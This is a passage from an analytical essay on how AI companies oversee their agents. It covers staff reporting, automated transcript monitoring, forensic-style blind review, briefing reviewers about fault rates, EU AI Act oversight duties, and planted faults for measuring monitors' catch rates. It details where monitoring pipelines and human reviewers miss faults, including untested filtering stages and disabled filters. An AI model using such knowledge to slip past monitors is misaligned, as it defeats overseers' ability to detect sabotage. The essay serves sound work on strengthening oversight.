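### Anthropic's staff as a safeguard

AI companies also rely on employees to notice odd behaviour while using a model for ordinary work. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included automated monitoring, human review of code, and employees routinely reporting surprising or worrying behaviour through feedback buttons and internal chat channels.

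The company said it had put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable staff reports were as a safeguard, and was not confident that every important kind of problem would come to its attention. It also had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). It expected investigators to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones.

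An absence of reports is hard to interpret without a catch rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem that employees could notice. Hearing no reports lowers that chance to about 1% if employees would report such a problem 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would report it 20% of the time.

Employees can also read their company's conclusion that the risk is very low. If that makes them less inclined to report odd behaviour, the next assessment will rest on fewer reports, and having fewer reports will look like an improvement in the model. There is no evidence that this has happened at Anthropic, but the company says staff are especially inclined to report problems during their first few days with a new model. This may be because a new model has more unfamiliar quirks, or because people stop looking once they are used to it.

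Human monitors see only a small part of what automated monitoring flags. In February, an AI model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for most employees, and it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The first model caught 91% to 100% of staged sabotage attempts in tests, but Anthropic had not tested the filtering step or the whole process from the first flag to the researcher's decision. The company has since expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

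METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined another of the February conclusions, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR, an outside evaluator with access to some unpublished material, found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, disclosed a failure that its staff had overlooked for almost a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the software that blocks help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking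 and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer.

Anthropic then had a model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though it depends on how much misuse the model missed in the millions of conversations that nobody read.

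The failure is more troubling for what it shows about the February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", and said that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. Until April, anyone at the company who read the original rating was relying partly on a filter that wasn't running. A blocked request leaves a record that someone can review, but the absence of records could mean either that the filter was off or that it had nothing to block.

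The August report also raised the rating for misalignment to "low". According to The Next Web, senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides of that decision. The company published a critique by one of its models, which had access to internal documents and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports".

The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. OpenAI checked its internal screening software against what employees had reported separately, but nobody has published a test of the staff themselves.

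## What to tell reviewers and what to keep from them

A company that relies on reviewers to notice an AI model's faults has to decide how much to tell them about the model. It can keep its opinion to itself, replace "the model is safe" with figures that reviewers can use, or add a warning against trusting the model too much. Forensic scientists have thought hard about withholding information. A fingerprint examiner who knows that the police have a suspect is in much the same position as a reviewer who knows that management trusts the model.

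### Looking at the print before the suspect

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiners had begun to find its features in the unclear print from Spain, and investigators criticized this reasoning as circular. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes *linear sequential unmasking*, a procedure that should prevent this. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print.

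The procedure also allows examiners to make only limited changes to their first analysis once they have seen the suspect's print, and they document each change, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence, in which experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, reads the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Examiners should never receive information that is irrelevant to the task, such as a criminal record, but Dror cites research in which fingerprint examiners received it over 40% of the time.

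*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before. When they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed four of 24 earlier judgments (17%), though only six examiners took part. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes another experiment, in which five examiners heard that a match they had once made was a known error, and four of them abandoned it. The article also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

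So irrelevant context can change expert judgments, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any new context. These experiments don't test whether sequential unmasking makes examiners more accurate. The argument for it is that information can't influence a judgment the examiner makes before learning it.

### The same procedure in a transcript queue

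In a queue of agent transcripts, the commands and changed files are like the crime-scene print. The agent's own summary of its work is more like the suspect's print, because a monitor who reads it first will tend to look for the steps it describes. A company could reveal the material in this order:

| Stage | What the monitor sees | What the monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request, the agent's commands and the files it changed | A rating from 1 (definitely sound) to 6 (definitely faulty), and the lines that decided it |
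| 2 | The agent's summary of its work | A second rating, with a reason for any change |
| 3 | The screening software's result and any earlier reviewer's verdict | A final rating, with a reason for any change |

The monitor never sees the agent's version number, the stated fault rate or the planned release date. The monitor has to read the user's request first, even though it could influence the rating, because deleting a test is not a fault if the user asked for it. Dror also recommends considering several hypotheses, so a monitor who finds a deleted test might write down a harmless and a harmful explanation before choosing a rating.

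The software should save each rating with a timestamp and prevent the monitor from overwriting it. The company can then use the first ratings to estimate the fault rate and the final ones to decide what to do. If a monitor withdraws a flag at stage 2 or 3, a second person should read the transcript with only the stage 1 material. Without such a rule, the first rating may achieve little. Physicians in the heart-sound trial also judged first but could revise, and some gave up correct diagnoses.

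The log also shows how the added context affects the monitors. Suppose they flag 60 transcripts at stage 1 and withdraw 25 of those flags after seeing "no issue found" from the screening software. If second readers find that 15 of the 25 transcripts are faulty, the software's result is causing monitors to drop correct flags. A company that kept only the final ratings would miss this.

If the later stages add one minute to a five-minute review, the 10,000 transcripts take 1,000 hours to review instead of 833. To save time, an organization could use all three stages for a random tenth of the queue and stop after stage 1 for the rest, but monitors would then sometimes miss a useful clue from the software.

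*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* also suggests *evidence line-ups*, in which the examiner would have to pick the right reference print from a set that includes decoys. A company could similarly give monitors a mix of unlabelled transcripts from its new agent, the previous version and a competitor's agent. Monitors might still flag too few transcripts, but a claim about the new agent couldn't easily make them more lenient towards it than towards the others.

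A serious objection to keeping the fault rate from monitors is that a true rate helps them decide whether an odd-looking transcript is faulty, whereas a suspect's criminal record has no bearing on whether two prints match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that people in forensics similarly argue that context makes decisions more accurate. It counters with a model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match, which markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. That model doesn't answer the objection when the information is relevant and true.

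Dror's point about *double counting* is a better answer. If a DNA analyst knows that a witness identified the suspect, the analyst's conclusion partly repeats the witness, and the court counts the same testimony twice. Suppose a company's tests put the odds that an agent is safe at 4 to 1, and a clean result from independent reviewers would multiply those odds by five, to 20 to 1. If the reviewers passed transcripts mainly because they knew the test results, the true odds are still close to 4 to 1. Knowing a fault rate can improve a monitor's verdicts and also make them useless for checking that rate.

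### Figures in place of "safe"

Some reviewers need to know how a system performs, and others will find out anyway. A company can at least give them figures with a date, a type of task and a description of how it got them. Suppose auditors read 600 of the coding agent's transcripts in March:

| Type of task | Faults found | Plausible range for the true rate | What the auditors could not have found |
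|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 3 of 300 | 0.2% to 2.9% | False statements about code they did not run |
| Changing databases | 24 of 300 | 5% to 12% | Damage that appears only weeks later |

The briefing should add that the company changed the underlying model in June, so the figures describe an older agent. It should also identify failures that the sample could easily have missed. For example, if the agent copies a password into a public file once in 5,000 runs, the 600 transcripts had about an 11% chance of including even one such case.

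Summarizing the same audit as "4.5% errors" would be accurate, but it would make the documentation look worse than it was and the database changes look better than they were. Monitors can also use the last column to see where to look. In the warehouse study, younger adults who learned how the system could fail checked it more than those who had read only praise.

The choice of statistic matters too. Suppose screening software flags 95% of faulty transcripts and passes 95% of sound ones. In the queue of 10,000, it flags 475 faulty and 475 sound transcripts. The company can truthfully say that the software catches 95% of faults, that it is right 95% of the time, or that half of the transcripts it flags and one in 362 of those it passes are faulty. Only the last description gives a monitor the probability that a particular flagged or passed transcript is faulty.

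Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared these three kinds of description. Sixty students steered simulated drones while a detector looked for people in the drones' photos. The students had to leave the steering display to check the photos. The researchers told one group how often the detector was right overall, another how often it was right when it raised an alarm and when it did not, and a third what shares of the threats and of the empty scenes it identified correctly.

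When the less reliable of two detectors gave no alert, it was right 92% of the time. Students who knew this left 84% of those cases unchecked, compared with 47% for students who knew the detector's overall accuracy and 38% for a third group, who had the statistics that were hardest to apply. Detection accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but the third group earned a lower total score than the other two because it spent more time away from the steering.

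Du and colleagues reasonably treat less checking as better use of the detector, because the students also had other work to do. But a reviewer whose only task is to find what the software missed could take the same figure, "one in 362", as a reason to stop looking. A company should probably give that figure to whoever decides how many passed transcripts to review, but not to the reviewers.

Du and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Operators of simulated drones used an automated target finder better when they knew how often it was right. But people who heard that an automated monitor's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" did no better than participants in a previous study who had heard nothing. In a sonar task, showing people how likely each signal was to be a target didn't help them tell targets from noise.

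Reviewers can also be told how a system balances misses against false alarms. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 people searched sonar images for mines with software that was right 83% of the time. On one setting, the software raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. On the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half of the participants were told the false-alarm rate.

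People who weren't told reported mines slightly more readily when the software also reported them more readily, while those who were told barely changed their threshold. The informed group also trusted the software more, but neither group was better at telling mines from other objects. A steady threshold would help a company compare results from month to month, though it wouldn't help reviewers find more faults. The briefing made a mistake that is easy to make with such figures, stating that false alarms would occur in 24% or 12% "of the trials". They could occur only in the half of the images without mines, so the true shares were 12% and 6%.

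Explaining how the system reached its answer may not help where reviewers need it most. *Transparent Automated Advice* tested this with 193 people who chose vehicles for simulated missions with advice from an automated aid. Showing more of the aid's calculations stopped people from wrongly rejecting its advice when it was right 65% of the time, but did not stop them from accepting bad advice when it was right 90% of the time. A system that a company calls safe is more like the more accurate aid. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple, readable explanations.

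### The warning in European law

The EU's AI Act relies partly on warnings. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The companies that develop these systems must enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias.

This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

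Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the organization that uses the system decides how many cases each person reviews, which affects how tired they get. Laux and Ruschemeier think these organizations should share the duty, because another article of the Act requires them to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and support. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as an obligation to display a notice.

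A regulator would struggle to prove a violation. One wrong approval doesn't show that the reviewer trusted the machine too much, and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of review, including time stamps that show how quickly people decided. They also point out that a provider could try to comply by making overseers doubt everything. Overseers would then wrongly reject good outputs, which would harm the organization using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

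They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. There is still time for this. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

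Article 14 could also limit how much a company may withhold, because it requires that overseers be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations. A provider that told them nothing would have trouble meeting that requirement. Sequential unmasking seems easier to reconcile with it. Before they start, reviewers could learn what kinds of faults the system produces and which ones testing could not have found, without being told how often those faults occur.

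### Whether awareness changes what people do

There is little evidence that knowing about automation bias makes people rely less on a machine. Dror calls the belief that people can overcome their biases by willpower an "illusion of control" and says that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Earlier reviews found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that urging people to be especially attentive does not stop their attention from fading. Lijo's AI reviewer noted that a claim was unverified but then usually did no checking.

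There is better evidence for warning reviewers about the machine's faults than about their own biases. In the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people who expected low reliability were better at detecting the software's one failure. The warning "this agent often reports database tests that it did not run" gives reviewers something to check, but "beware of automation bias" doesn't help them choose which transcripts to reread. The first warning is probably more effective, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

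Reviewers also need to be able to act on a warning. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Telling those advisers about automation bias would have made little difference. EDPS does not interpret the law, but its conditions for effective oversight include not only awareness but also a working way to override the system, the information needed to judge it, and real authority to disagree.

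### Who needs the fault rate

Withholding a fault rate may protect reviewers from a false claim, but it could also make them waste effort and set poor thresholds. The table uses the formula for the best threshold to show how serious this is for the same monitor as before, with a d′ of 2.5, 500 faults among 10,000 transcripts, and a miss counted as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| What the monitor knows or believes | Faults caught | False alarms | Total harm, counted in false alarms |
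|---|---|---|---|
| The true fault rate and the costs | 449 | 1,040 | 2,060 |
| The costs and a false rate of 0.5% | 315 | 143 | 3,850 |
| The costs only, so assumes that half of the transcripts are faulty | 496 | 4,550 | 4,630 |
| Neither, so flags whatever looks more faulty than sound | 447 | 1,004 | 2,060 |

The objection is right about the monitor who knows only the costs. That monitor does even more harm than the one who believes the false rate. A real monitor would soon notice that most transcripts are sound, but the early false alarms could overwhelm the escalation staff.

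The monitor who knows neither how rare faults are nor how harmful it is to miss one does as well as the monitor who knows both, but only by luck. Faults are about 19 times rarer than sound transcripts, and missing one is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the two ratios almost cancel out. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, the uninformed monitor would make about 1,060 errors and the informed one about 310.

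The people who design the review process can calculate the threshold for flagging from the measured fault rate and the consequences of mistakes, so that monitors don't have to. The designers can then give monitors example transcripts, some just suspicious enough to flag and some not quite. Monitors judge each transcript against these examples rather than by how safe they believe the agent is. If they flag too many sound transcripts, the designers can change the examples.

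The designers can also use fault rates to decide which transcripts people read. Suppose the queue contains 8,000 documentation tasks, of which 1% are faulty, and 2,000 database changes, of which 21% are faulty. The company can pay for 400 hours of review, enough for 4,800 transcripts. A random 4,800 would contain about 240 faults, and monitors with an 80% catch rate would find about 192. If they instead read every database change and a random 2,800 of the documentation tasks, those transcripts would contain about 448 faults, and the monitors would find about 358 while reading just as carefully.

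This division of labour shifts the risk to the designers. If they believe a false claim about documentation tasks, they may stop sending those tasks to reviewers, and then nobody will find out that the claim is wrong. Reviewers therefore need to check a minimum random sample of every type of task, however safe it seems. The designers also need fault rates that don't come solely from reviewers' flags, because otherwise the faults that reviewers miss will distort the allocation.

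### When reviewers already know

Even if a company removes an agent's fault rate from its review software, its monitors may learn about the agent's reliability elsewhere. They may read the news or the company's safety reports, hear executives call the agent reliable, or use it every day for their own work. They may also recognize a version by its writing style even without a label. A programmer who approves an agent's commands knows which product it is.

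Monitors can also learn from the queue itself. In the example above, about 9% of the transcripts they read are faulty, compared with 5% of the whole queue, and they will gradually notice that database changes go wrong more often. Their thresholds may then drift from the ones in the examples. Mixing the two types of task would make the pattern less obvious, but an experienced monitor would probably still see it.

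A company can test how much its reviewers know by asking them to guess the agent's version and fault rate, just as researchers in some clinical trials ask patients to guess whether they received the drug or the placebo. If most guesses match the company's published figure, the review isn't blind, and the company should give everyone the dated, detailed version of that figure. Either way, it should tell reviewers that it withholds some information and explain why. Otherwise they may rely on rumours or assume that something is wrong.

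At a small company, the person who measured the fault rate may also be the only one qualified to review transcripts. Dror's remedy for a similar problem in forensics is *compartmentalization*, in which the investigator who collected fingerprints at the scene does not compare them in the laboratory. A company with two qualified people could have each review the agent that the other tested. A company with only one would need an outside reviewer.

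Hiding the figures also doesn't hide what the employer wants. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from a fair AI system and others from an unfair one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied. A monitor who has never seen a fault rate can still guess that the company would prefer to release the agent on time.

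## Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

A company can't tell from its reviewers' reports alone whether they are still vigilant, however carefully it words its briefings. Suppose the reviewers of a coding agent find 90 real faults in 10,000 transcripts one quarter and 60 in another 10,000 the next. Either the agent improved or the reviewers missed a larger share of the faults. If management assumes the agent improved and announces it, it treats any missed faults as evidence of safety, as in the feedback loop described earlier.

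A company can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by adding known faults, called *planted faults*, to the review queue and measuring the share that reviewers flag. Dividing the number of real faults found by that rate gives an estimate of how many existed. If reviewers found 90 real faults and caught 60% of the planted ones, the estimate is 150 real faults.

| | Real faults found | Planted faults caught (of 100) | Real faults that probably existed |
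|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Second quarter, if the agent improved | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Second quarter, if the monitors became less vigilant | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| Second quarter, if both got worse | 60 | 30 | 200 |

### Choosing, hiding and scoring the faults

Real faults discovered outside review, such as through a customer's complaint, make the best planted faults because they include kinds that reviewers tend to miss. In their hospital study, Evans and colleagues included some mammograms taken a year or two before diagnosis, which a radiologist had read as normal although the tumour was visible in hindsight.

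A company without enough real faults can plant them in fault-free transcripts, but it has to keep the rest of each transcript consistent with the change. If the agent now deletes a test at step 40, the test count at step 60 must be one lower. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants faults in records of AI agents' work, sets some useful conditions. Each planted fault should match a documented kind of agent failure, and people should check a sample to confirm that the faults are real. A simple program that looks only for traces of tampering should also be unable to identify the altered records.

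The human check matters because a planted "fault" can turn out to be harmless. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had AI models review code for computer chips. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs worked and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the faults the models seemed to miss. A manager who planted such items would count reviewers' correct approvals as misses.

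Reviewers can know that the company plants faults, but they can't know which items are planted or when. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and identity numbers, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. A company similarly needs to tell reviewers that an item was planted when they try to report it, so that nobody investigates an invented password leak. It also has to keep planted items out of its training data and its published fault counts.

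The company must decide where in the process to plant the faults. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. A fault planted among those 50 tests only the reviewers, while one planted in the agent's ordinary activity also tests the software that selects transcripts for review. If two layers of software and a human reviewer each catch 80% of the faults that reach them, the whole process catches only 51%. Collecting 100 results would also take almost a year if the company planted two faults a week among the 50 transcripts.

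The test needs sound items as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted fault. In Mahmud's test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of the faulty designs but also rejected 59% of the correct ones. Reviewers should also say what the fault is. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the defect in only 41%.

Afterwards, the company can show reviewers the planted faults they missed, which it can't do with the real ones.

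### How much 100 planted faults can tell a company

If monitors catch 80 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they catch 16 of 20, it runs from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be much use. With 320 of 400, it narrows to between 76% and 84%.

This uncertainty carries over to the estimate of real faults. If monitors catch 60 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. The 90 real faults they caught in the first quarter could then be out of a total of anywhere from about 130 to 180, and chance variation in which real faults they noticed widens that range further.

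The catch rate also affects what a company can conclude when its reviewers find nothing. Lijo requires roughly 300 clean audits for a claim of under 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), but that is enough only if auditors never miss a fault. If they catch only 60% of planted faults, the company needs about 500.

### False threats in airport luggage

Many airports plant faults all day. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. Screeners in the EU who score below a set threshold have to take extra training.

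Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in score. Planted faults can help a company find its weaker reviewers and see whether a team is improving.

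But the screeners caught 79% of real items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projections should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats. The same gap would lead a company to underestimate its agent's faults. If monitors catch 80% of planted faults but only 60% of real ones, a company that finds 90 real faults would use the planted rate to estimate that there were about 113, when there were actually 150.

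Individual scores also need a lot of data. With about 100 projections per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 in the last half-year, when most screeners were scoring very high, would have taken 324 projections each. If a company disciplines a monitor for missing three of ten planted faults, those misses may have been due to chance.

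The scores may have risen because screeners improved, or because they began to recognize the images. Some projections also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from one airport. They judged that 34% either showed an implausible scenario or had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% for items projected into trays of loose belongings and 8% for items projected into bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

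Instant feedback also has a drawback. When the system reports that it has not projected a threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A company could avoid this by giving reviewers their results once a week.

Covert tests use physical objects, which avoids the problem of fake-looking images, but their results vary widely. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* describes tests in 2015 in which US government auditors with no specialized training got weapons and fake explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Fortune (2017), citing an ABC News source, reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. Equipment and procedures caused some of these failures, so the figures are not catch rates for screeners alone, but they are still far worse than the European airport's results. This is probably partly because the US auditors were looking for weaknesses, while the European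 airport was doing routine quality control. The catch rate depends heavily on who chooses the planted faults.

### Planted faults or a second reader

Reading planted faults takes time that a company could use for a second reader. Chen and Howe (2016) compared these two uses of time in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe tested an alternative in which only one person reads each image and uses the time saved to read extra images that always contain a target. These extra images are called *catch trials*, and readers receive feedback on them.

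The participants, mostly students, searched noisy pictures for a faint letter T in one experiment and a blurry, tumour-like disk in the other. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and the catch trials raised the overall rate to 44%. Participants knew why the catch trials were included.

With catch trials, people found more targets in the ordinary images but also raised more false alarms. In the disk experiment, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Participants seem to have lowered their threshold for reporting a target without getting better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Overall sensitivity was about the same as with double reading, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

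Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed. With catch trials, a flag stood if either of two later reviewers accepted it, whereas with double reading, a flag from one reader needed a single reviewer's approval. The more lenient catch-trial rule may have caused some of the extra false alarms.

Because the two methods performed equally, a company has a slight reason to prefer planted faults, which also measure the catch rate. But the result gives little reason to expect that planting many faults will make reviewers more discerning.

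Second readers may also help less than they seem to. Chen and Howe cite a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. If two readers each catch 80 of 100 planted faults and their misses are independent, they will catch about 96 between them. If they have 15 misses in common, they will catch only 85. A reassuring memo that both have read could easily increase this overlap. The second reader should therefore work without seeing the first one's verdict, and preferably without having read the memo.

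Two monitors can also provide an estimate without planted faults, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one monitor finds 90 real faults, another finds 80, and 72 of these are the same. The second monitor found 80% of the faults the first one found, so the second monitor's 80 faults are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 100. The method fails when both monitors overlook the same difficult faults, because the overlap is then misleadingly large and the estimated total is too low.

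### Planted faults that are too easy

Mahmud compared real and planted errors in the same 42 chip designs. The real errors were made by AI models that write code, and each planted one changed a single operator. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a changed symbol is easy to see, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by code written to look right. The text around a fault in an agent's transcript is often just as plausible.

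Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that decides whether to show people an AI's answers to questions about a database. Checks that relied on an AI judge caught 70% to 90% of the errors planted in correct answers, but the system's overall score withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were really wrong. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each planted error was a kind that a particular check was designed to catch. Many real errors are harder to spot, such as a valid query that answers a slightly different question.

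In an extreme case, the way faults are planted can guarantee that they are caught. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes software that looked for flaws in research papers partly by searching for certain phrases. The first version of the planting program wrote those phrases into the papers, and the software detected 100% of the flaws. The researchers then switched to deleting evidence or rewriting sections without the phrases. A company makes a similar mistake if it plants only the examples from its reviewers' training slides.

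The mix of faults matters as much as their difficulty. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026), nearly all of 18 AI judges flagged visible contradictions in packages of research material, such as budgets that didn't match, but only one or two noticed when a required item was missing. The same judges could score above 90% or around 10%, depending on which kind of fault the tester planted more often.

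A company can reduce this problem by estimating each type of fault separately. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors, suggests dividing the number found of each type by its catch rate. If reviewers catch 10% of a type and find three, the estimated total is 30. The method fails for types that reviewers never catch, because they find none. It is also unknown how well the 100 planted errors represent the mistakes in real papers.

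Most of this evidence comes from AI reviewers and software, but the airport results suggest that planted faults are also easier for people to catch. A company should treat its measured catch rate as an upper estimate unless it has planted real faults that reviewers previously missed.

### How planting changes the reviewers

Planting faults makes faults more common in the queue, and people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Adding 100 transcripts with planted faults to 10,000 others that contain 500 real faults raises the fault rate from 5% to 5.9%. If the agent produces just 10 real faults in 10,000 transcripts, the same 100 raise the rate elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. The test can therefore change reviewers' vigilance more when the agent is safer. Spreading the planted faults over a longer period reduces this effect.

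A company may welcome the extra vigilance. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted short blocks in which half of the bags had targets and people received feedback. People then missed targets at as low a rate when targets were rare as they did in the blocks, though they raised more false alarms. In other studies, the effect of such blocks faded within a few dozen images.

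The type of planted fault also matters. Wolfe and colleagues found that putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not reduce how often people missed a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting dozens of deleted tests might likewise do little to keep monitors alert for leaked passwords.

If planting faults does raise vigilance, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If a company stops planting because the results look good, its catch rate may fall, and it will no longer have any way to detect the drop.

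### An experiment on confident briefings

A company could use planted faults to measure how much its stated confidence affects its own reviewers. It could randomly give each of 40 reviewers one of two written briefings. Both would explain the agent's task and the kinds of faults to look for. The confident version would add that the agent had passed an audit and made errors in under 1% of its work. The neutral version would leave out the agent's record.

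Each monitor would then read the same 400 transcripts, 20 of them with planted faults. Experts would already have confirmed that the other 380 were sound, so the researchers could also count false alarms. At five minutes a transcript, this would take each monitor about 33 hours. The software would record how long monitors spent on each transcript and which parts they opened, to help the researchers tell whether a drop in the catch rate came from a higher threshold for flagging a fault or from less careful reading.

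The company might not have to lie, since "under 1%" could be true of the agent's work as a whole but not of the selected queue. The researchers should still explain the experiment afterwards and keep its verdicts out of real decisions.

Suppose the neutral group catches 80% of planted faults and the confident group catches 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of verdicts on planted faults needed in each group is

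n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

This figure is correct only if the verdicts are independent. Some monitors are consistently better than others, so 20 verdicts from one person give the researchers less information than one verdict each from 20 people. To correct for this, they multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted faults each monitor sees and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's results are to each other. The table is based on an assumed ρ of 0.1.

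| Planted faults per monitor | Verdicts needed per group | Monitors needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 135 |
| 10 | 257 | 26 |
| 20 | 392 | 20 |
| 50 | 797 | 16 |

Planting more faults per monitor soon stops helping. The experiment needs at least 14 monitors per group, however many faults each one sees. ρ is unknown, so a small pilot should estimate it first.

Researchers would need far more monitors to detect a smaller effect. To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 75% with 20 planted faults per monitor, they would need almost 160 monitors per group, so several companies would probably have to work together. If a study of 40 monitors found no significant difference, a five-point drop would still be quite possible.

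Monitors who sit together might also compare briefings. Assigning whole teams to one briefing or the other would prevent this, but members of a team tend to resemble each other, so the experiment would need even more people.

### Who should run the test

A manager who has announced that an agent is safe has reason to hope for a high catch rate, because a low one would make the manager's evidence for that claim look weak. The manager could raise the rate without being dishonest, by choosing familiar faults or discarding awkward cases as unfair.

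An organization's tests of itself can be unreliable, as the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, found. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that the TSA had hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. At most of these airports, the contractor's results differed from the local staff's, and TSA officials said that screeners had done worse in the contractor's tests. Local officials often had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize.

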